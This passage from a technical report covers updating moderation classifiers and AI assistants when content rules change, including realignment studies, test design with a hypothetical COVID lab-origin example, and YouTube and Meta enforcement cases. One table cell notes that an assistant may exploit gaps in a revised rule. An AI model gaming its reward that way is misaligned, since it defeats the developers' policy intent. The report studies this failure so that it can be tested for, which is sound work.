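and averages the results. After a rule change, this average can mislead. Suppose an assistant's compliance with a rule on weapons falls from 97% to 91% after an update, and its compliance with a withdrawn health rule falls from 90% to 10%. Average forgetting is 43 points, but the 80-point drop is what the developers wanted and only the 6-point drop is damage. They should measure forgetting on the unchanged rules alone.

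Keeping the new assistant close to earlier versions on every prompt would also preserve the withdrawn rule, much as rehearsal with old labels does. TRACE restricts the assistant in this way only on retained pairs. Removing the restriction raised the Llama model's compliance with the new policy slightly, from 70.7% to 71.5%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2% to 64.1%.

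With the restriction in place, TRACE left scores on general knowledge and school mathematics almost unchanged, but scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, fell from 81.4% to 78.2%. None of these tests measures whether the assistant still follows its older safety rules. The attack results are more relevant, but Sen Sharma and colleagues give no success rates for the models before realignment, so TRACE may have weakened the models' resistance to attacks or failed to improve it as much as retraining did.

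PolicyAlign's tests include the original models, and safety improved on all four benchmarks for each of the three main models. That is reassuring for an update that adds restrictions, since training an assistant to refuse more requests is unlikely to weaken its existing refusals. Relaxing a rule is riskier, because an assistant that learns to answer questions about vaccine side effects might also become more willing to give dangerous advice about doses. Wu and colleagues did not test for this.

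Neither study applied one policy change after another. Chen and colleagues compared seven methods on sequences of ordinary language tasks, using T5-Large, a fairly small model. When the model learned the tasks one after another with a single adapter, average forgetting was 40 points. A method that kept the tasks' adapters from overlapping reduced this to 9 points. On one benchmark, the single-adapter model's average score also varied with task order, from 34% in one order to 56% in another. If safety updates behave similarly, two companies could adopt the same rules in different orders and end up with assistants that follow them differently.

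## Choosing, testing and releasing an update

The update a rule needs depends largely on how the rule changed. An engineer can apply a new election window by changing two dates, but a new definition of harassment may take weeks of labelling, even if both were one-paragraph edits.

### Starting from the change

When a rule applies only between set dates, an engineer can change those dates in a table without retraining the model, provided the model's training labels didn't depend on the date. If they did, the model must first be retrained on new labels.

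A withdrawn rule is easy to remove from a system that keeps it separate. If a filter has one output per rule, an engineer can ignore the output for the withdrawn rule. In a policy-conditioned classifier, an editor should replace the ban with an explicit permission, since deleting the ban may have little effect. In a precedent library, moderators relabel the cases that violated only the withdrawn rule. An ordinary classifier with a single score has no separate part for the rule, so the team has to train it further or send posts on the rule's subject to a model that reads the current policy. An assistant that has learned to refuse will probably need realignment, although a system prompt may be enough for a large model.

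When a boundary shifts, the team should first check whether a new threshold would be enough, which requires only the frozen classifier's scores for the relabelled golden set. For an exemption, AUROC measures how reliably posts that still violate the policy score higher than the newly allowed ones. If it is 0.98, some threshold will separate the two groups fairly well. If it is about 0.5, moving the threshold won't help, and the team can then try editing the policy, provided someone can state the new boundary in a sentence that reviewers all apply the same way. If reviewers agree about the cases but not about the sentence, precedents are a better choice.

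A newly recognised harm needs a written definition and new labels before anyone trains a model on it. While reviewers are still labelling, a policy-conditioned classifier can use the definition to send them likely violations without removing any content itself.

| Update | Time to take effect | Expert labour | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Minutes | Labelling a sample to choose the value | None added | Unrelated posts cross the threshold too |
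| Edited policy text | Minutes | Drafting the text and labelling test posts | High, because the model reads the policy with every post | The model keeps to its learned idea of harm, especially when the edit is an exemption |
| Relabelled precedents | Hours to days | Finding and rereading the affected cases | Moderate, for extraction and search on every post | Cases that moderators missed keep voting for the old label |
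| Corrected reward model | Minutes if it reads the policy, weeks if it needs new comparisons, and no effect on users until the assistant trains on it | Checking scores or judging new comparisons | Only during training | The old bias survives in the scores, or the assistant exploits gaps in the new rule |
| Further training | Hours of computing for a small model, plus time to prepare the data | Labelling or checking examples for each changed clause | None added | The model follows other rules less reliably |

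The times in the table don't include testing. An editor can change a policy in a minute, but experts need about as long to label test posts for that edit as they do for a retrained model. To benefit from the faster edit, the team has to prepare the test set before the rule takes effect. Developers had 86 days to do this before Minnesota's nudification law took effect, but they may have no time to prepare for a sudden reversal.

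A team can also combine updates, for example by editing the policy text to meet the deadline and then, once it has enough labels, training a small filter that costs less to run. It generally makes sense to start with the cheapest update that could work and move to a more expensive one only if that one fails its tests.

### Tests before release

The test set needs posts whose correct label changed, posts whose label stayed the same, and near-identical pairs that fall on opposite sides of the new boundary. A classifier that ignored the change would do well on the unchanged posts. If the platform had withdrawn a ban, a classifier that allowed everything would label all the changed posts correctly. The pairs are needed because neither classifier could label both posts in a pair correctly.

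Lu and colleagues kept both the original and the revised label for every Xiaohongshu post, so they could have reported results separately for posts whose labels changed and posts whose labels did not. Their main results combine the two groups. After the policy change, CaseLaw's average recall was 82.8%. If that figure is treated as accuracy, it could describe a system that was right on 84% of unchanged posts and 78% of changed ones, or one that was right on 90% and 54%. The second system would have learned much less of the new policy.

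In a hypothetical example, a platform bans the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, then withdraws the ban but keeps its rules against fake cures, hatred and threats. Its classifier takes the policy text as input, and an editor has replaced the ban with the sentence "Posts that say COVID-19 came from a laboratory are allowed."

The platform's experts collect 200 posts whose label changes from violating to allowed because they make the claim and break no other rule. They add 800 posts whose label stays the same, half violating and half allowed. They also write 100 pairs of posts. In one pair, the allowed post reads "It came out of a lab and nobody will admit it", and the violating post reads "It came out of a lab and a spoonful of bleach will kill it."

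The team sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. For the unchanged posts, it allows a drop of up to one percentage point from the old policy's result. A pair counts as correct only if the classifier gets both posts right.

| Test | Correct with the old policy text | Pass mark | Correct with the new policy text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 changed posts | 8 | 180 | 191 | Pass |
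| 800 unchanged posts | 760 | 752 | 753 | Pass |
| 100 pairs | 4 | 85 | 38 | Fail |

Accuracy on the 1,000 single posts rises from 76.8% to 94.4%, so a team that hadn't tested on the pairs would probably have released this update. In 57 of the 62 failed pairs, the classifier allows both posts. It now applies the withdrawal too widely, allowing posts that recommend bleach as long as they also mention a laboratory.

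The classifier fails in the same way on some of the unchanged posts, but on too few to affect the result much. Only 15 of the 800 combine the laboratory claim with another violation. The classifier used to catch all 15 and now misses 12, but small gains on other posts offset most of that loss.

The likely cause is the new sentence, which permits whole posts instead of just a claim. A better version would be "The claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory does not by itself violate this policy. A post that makes it must still follow every other rule." If the pairs still fail, the team can delete the laboratory claim from each violating post and test what is left. If the classifier flags the advice about bleach on its own but allows it beside the claim, the permission is still overriding the other rules. If it allows the advice in both cases, the problem is the rule on fake cures. By then the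 editor will have tuned the wording to these 100 pairs, so the final test needs new ones.

In a precedent library, the same result would suggest that newly allowed laboratory cases are outweighing the cases about fake cures. After further training, it would suggest that the training data contained too few posts combining the two.

Even 800 posts can't confirm a fall as small as one point. The classifier lost 19 posts that it used to get right and gained 12 that it used to get wrong, a net loss of seven. If b is the number lost and c the number gained, the 95% margin on the net change is about

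1.96 × √(b + c) = 1.96 × √31 ≈ 11 posts

so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 2.2 points to a rise of 0.5. A team that needs more certainty has to label more posts, or look closely at the 19 losses, which is cheaper and in this case would have revealed the pattern.

The choice of measure matters as much as the pass mark. Tian and colleagues suggest that a team could require a prompt to exceed a single non-expert reviewer's informedness (recall minus the false positive rate) by 5%. In Pinterest's tests on adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a balanced prompt had an F1 only 0.5 points below the reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher and its informedness 25.3 points lower. It might have met a pass mark based on F1 alone.

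A reward model needs the same tests, with pairs of answers instead of posts. The changed items are pairs whose correct order has reversed. After the withdrawal, for example, an answer that calls the origin of the virus an open question should outscore one that treats a laboratory origin as disproved. For an assistant, the items are questions. Experts read several answers to each because the assistant may answer properly once and refuse the next time.

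### Releasing the update

A platform needs to record enough about each decision that someone who questions a removal months later can reconstruct it. The record should include the date, the score, every clause the post broke, and the versions of everything that produced the decision, including the policy, model, prompt, threshold and any list of claims or election dates. If a platform stores only "removed, 3 March", it can't find the posts to reconsider when it withdraws a clause.

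Keeping versions of the golden set also helps a team find out why results have changed. As Tian and colleagues describe, Pinterest periodically reruns a language model with the same prompt on the version that provided its baseline score. The test is identical, so a different score suggests an engineering fault, such as a bug or a change in other software. Pinterest also tests the model on the newest items in the golden set, where a lower score suggests that the model can't handle new kinds of content.

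Before the updated model acts on anything, it should judge live traffic in a trial, while the old model continues to make the decisions. Engineers record where the two disagree, and experts label a sample of those posts under the new policy. With two labels, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share D of posts and the new model is right on a share q of those, then

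reduction in the error rate = D × (2q − 1)

If the old and new models disagree on 3% of posts and the new one is right on 80% of those, its error rate is 1.8 percentage points lower. Experts label only the posts where the models disagree, so 400 labels are enough to estimate this difference with a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

If the models disagree on far more traffic than the rule change should affect, such as 9% when the estimate from the golden set was 2.7%, the update has probably changed something else too. The trial can't reveal mistakes that both models make, such as missing a new harm, or show how users will react. It can start before the new rule takes effect, because experts can already use its text to label posts.

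Pinterest has used a similar comparison to measure violating content, though not to remove it. According to Dobi and colleagues, it publishes a figure based on a language model's labels only if the differences from a majority vote of three reviewers fall within limits set for each policy. Labelling with the model instead of the three reviewers was more than 30 times cheaper and ten times faster.

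Meta can introduce changes gradually in its matching banks, the collections of images that its software looks for on Facebook and Instagram. For each bank, it can choose whether a match leads to advice for reviewers, a warning screen or deletion, and whether the software checks only new uploads or older posts too. A cautious team could first use a new bank to advise reviewers and leave deleting older posts until last.

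A temporary rule should have an end date in the system from the day it starts, and someone has to decide what happens on that date. If the rule lapses automatically, a forgotten renewal could leave a platform without it during an emergency. If it continues until someone acts, it may stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. A warning two weeks before the end date gives the policy's owner time to decide whether to renew the rule and engineers time to test the system without it.

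The end date also has to apply to anything that people stored under the rule. Meta wrote in its response to the Oversight Board that its teams sometimes fill banks before high-risk periods such as elections. If the entries stay after the rule ends, the software will keep removing content that matches them.

Finally, the team needs to be able to restore an earlier release. It should save each release as a complete set, because an old model may not have been tested with a new threshold. It should also decide in advance when to restore one, for example if the share of appeals that reviewers uphold doubles. But an earlier release also enforces the earlier rule. If the invented platform restored its old classifier and policy, it would again ban the laboratory claim, and reviewers would have to judge posts about the claim until the team had repaired the update.

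### YouTube's offer to terminated creators

An update corrects future decisions but doesn't restore the posts and channels that a platform has already removed. By October 2020, YouTube had removed about 200,000 videos in its pandemic enforcement. One of its executives confirmed that this figure was roughly right in testimony quoted by Raskin. Some creators lost whole channels for repeated violations.

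Alphabet's lawyers wrote to the House Judiciary Committee on 23 September 2025 that YouTube would "provide an opportunity for all creators to rejoin the platform" if it had terminated their channels for repeatedly violating COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in effect, CBS News reported. YouTube had terminated channels under its election rules through 2023 and under its COVID-19 rules through 2024.

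Some people expected more than the letter promised. Deseret News reported that YouTube would restore thousands of accounts. Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, wrote that Google had agreed to let all creators removed over political speech return, according to Blaze Media's *YouTube offers 'second chances' to banned creators*. The commentators Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes soon started new channels, and YouTube removed them. YouTube said its programme had not opened and terminated users still could not create channels, according to a statement reproduced in Fandom Pulse's *YouTube Issues Statement After Nick Fuentes And Alex Jones' New YouTube Channels*.

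YouTube announced the programme on 8 October, according to PPC Land's *YouTube launches pilot program for terminated creators*. The terms in the company's *Second chances on YouTube* are narrower than the letter might suggest. Creators must wait a year after termination, and those whose requests succeed get a new channel without their old videos or subscribers, though they may upload any old video that meets the current rules. YouTube excludes people it removed for copyright infringement or for breaking its Creator Responsibility policies. It also considers whether a creator's violations were severe or persistent and whether their conduct on or off the platform caused harm.

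The persistence test could undermine the letter's offer, which was for creators who had repeatedly broken retired rules. YouTube doesn't explain in its terms whether those violations count as persistent. If they do, a withdrawn rule can still keep someone off the platform. In August 2026 YouTube's help page still described the programme as a gradual pilot that not every eligible creator could use. YouTube does not appear to have published how many creators it has readmitted.

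A successful appeal is better for a creator than a new channel because it restores the old one. YouTube allows appeals for one year after a termination and judges them by the policy in force at the time of the appeal. If the same terms applied in 2023, a creator terminated that January over claims about the 2020 election could have appealed after YouTube withdrew the rule in June and recovered the channel. A creator terminated a year earlier would have run out of time before the withdrawal, and could only request a new channel more than two years later.

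There is a case for treating a termination under a retired rule differently from a mistaken one. The creator broke a rule that applied at the time, and a platform may reasonably want people to follow its rules even if it later changes them. But the termination continues to affect the creator after the platform has decided that such videos can stay up. YouTube's new channels are a compromise, since they end the exclusion without reversing the original decision. The outcome of a request for a new channel shouldn't become a training label, because the request doesn't reopen that decision. A rejection may reflect the creator's conduct elsewhere and doesn't show that their old videos would break today's rules.

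### The cartoon in Meta's matching bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user posted a Colombian police cartoon that never broke any of Meta's rules. A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a matching bank for criminal organisations, and Meta's software removed the post 16 months after it went up because it matched that entry. By then the post had three views and no user reports.

Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. That reduces careless errors, but it does little to prevent mistakes when both reviewers misread an image in the same way. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under its rule on violence and incitement, which the cartoon didn't break either.

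Nearly all the other appeals over the image succeeded, but each restored only one post. The image stayed in the bank, so the software could remove the next copy. After the Board raised the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals, along with the strikes and restrictions on users' accounts. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the number of removals.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries that lead to many successful appeals, set time limits for removing wrong ones and publish error rates for each policy. In a response last updated in June 2023, Meta partly agreed to the reassessments. It wrote that for some banks, its teams pick out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. It declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people without more context.

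A rule change can cause the same failure even if no reviewer makes a mistake. An entry that was correct when someone added it becomes wrong when the platform withdraws the rule, but the software keeps removing copies. If each entry records the clause it falls under, engineers can find the affected entries the same day, without waiting for appeals.

Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of images that its systems should leave alone. When the company bans something new, entries in these banks can become outdated and could protect banned images from removal. These mistakes are harder to notice because nobody would appeal when an image stays up.

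### Old labels

After a rule change, a team has to decide whether to delete the labels made under the old rule, correct them, or keep them with their dates. Deleting them prevents anyone from training a model on the withdrawn rule, and privacy may sometimes require it. But the team then can't measure the policy delta, restore the labels if the rule returns, or check whether an old decision was right.

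Overwriting the labels keeps the examples useful for training, but it makes decisions that were correct at the time look like errors. For example, a reviewer who removed 100 posts about a laboratory origin while the ban was in force would score zero on those posts against the new labels.

It is safer to keep each old label with its policy version and add the new one beside it, as Pinterest does in its golden set. Only labels valid under the current policy should go into training. A label that was wrong from the start, like the one on the cartoon, needs a note marking it as an error, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence of an earlier rule.

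The team needs to reread only some posts when a ban is added or withdrawn. If a post violates the policy whenever it breaks at least one clause, a new ban can only change labels from "allowed" to "violating", and withdrawing a ban can only do the reverse. After withdrawing a ban, the team can therefore limit its search to posts that reviewers removed under that clause.

The team updating a classifier should not automatically relabel every post removed for claiming a laboratory origin, because a reviewer who finds one violation may not look for another. Of 700 such posts, perhaps 60 also recommend bleach. Marking all 700 as allowed will teach the next classifier to allow bleach recommendations in posts that make this claim, which is the mistake that the pairs revealed in the invented update.
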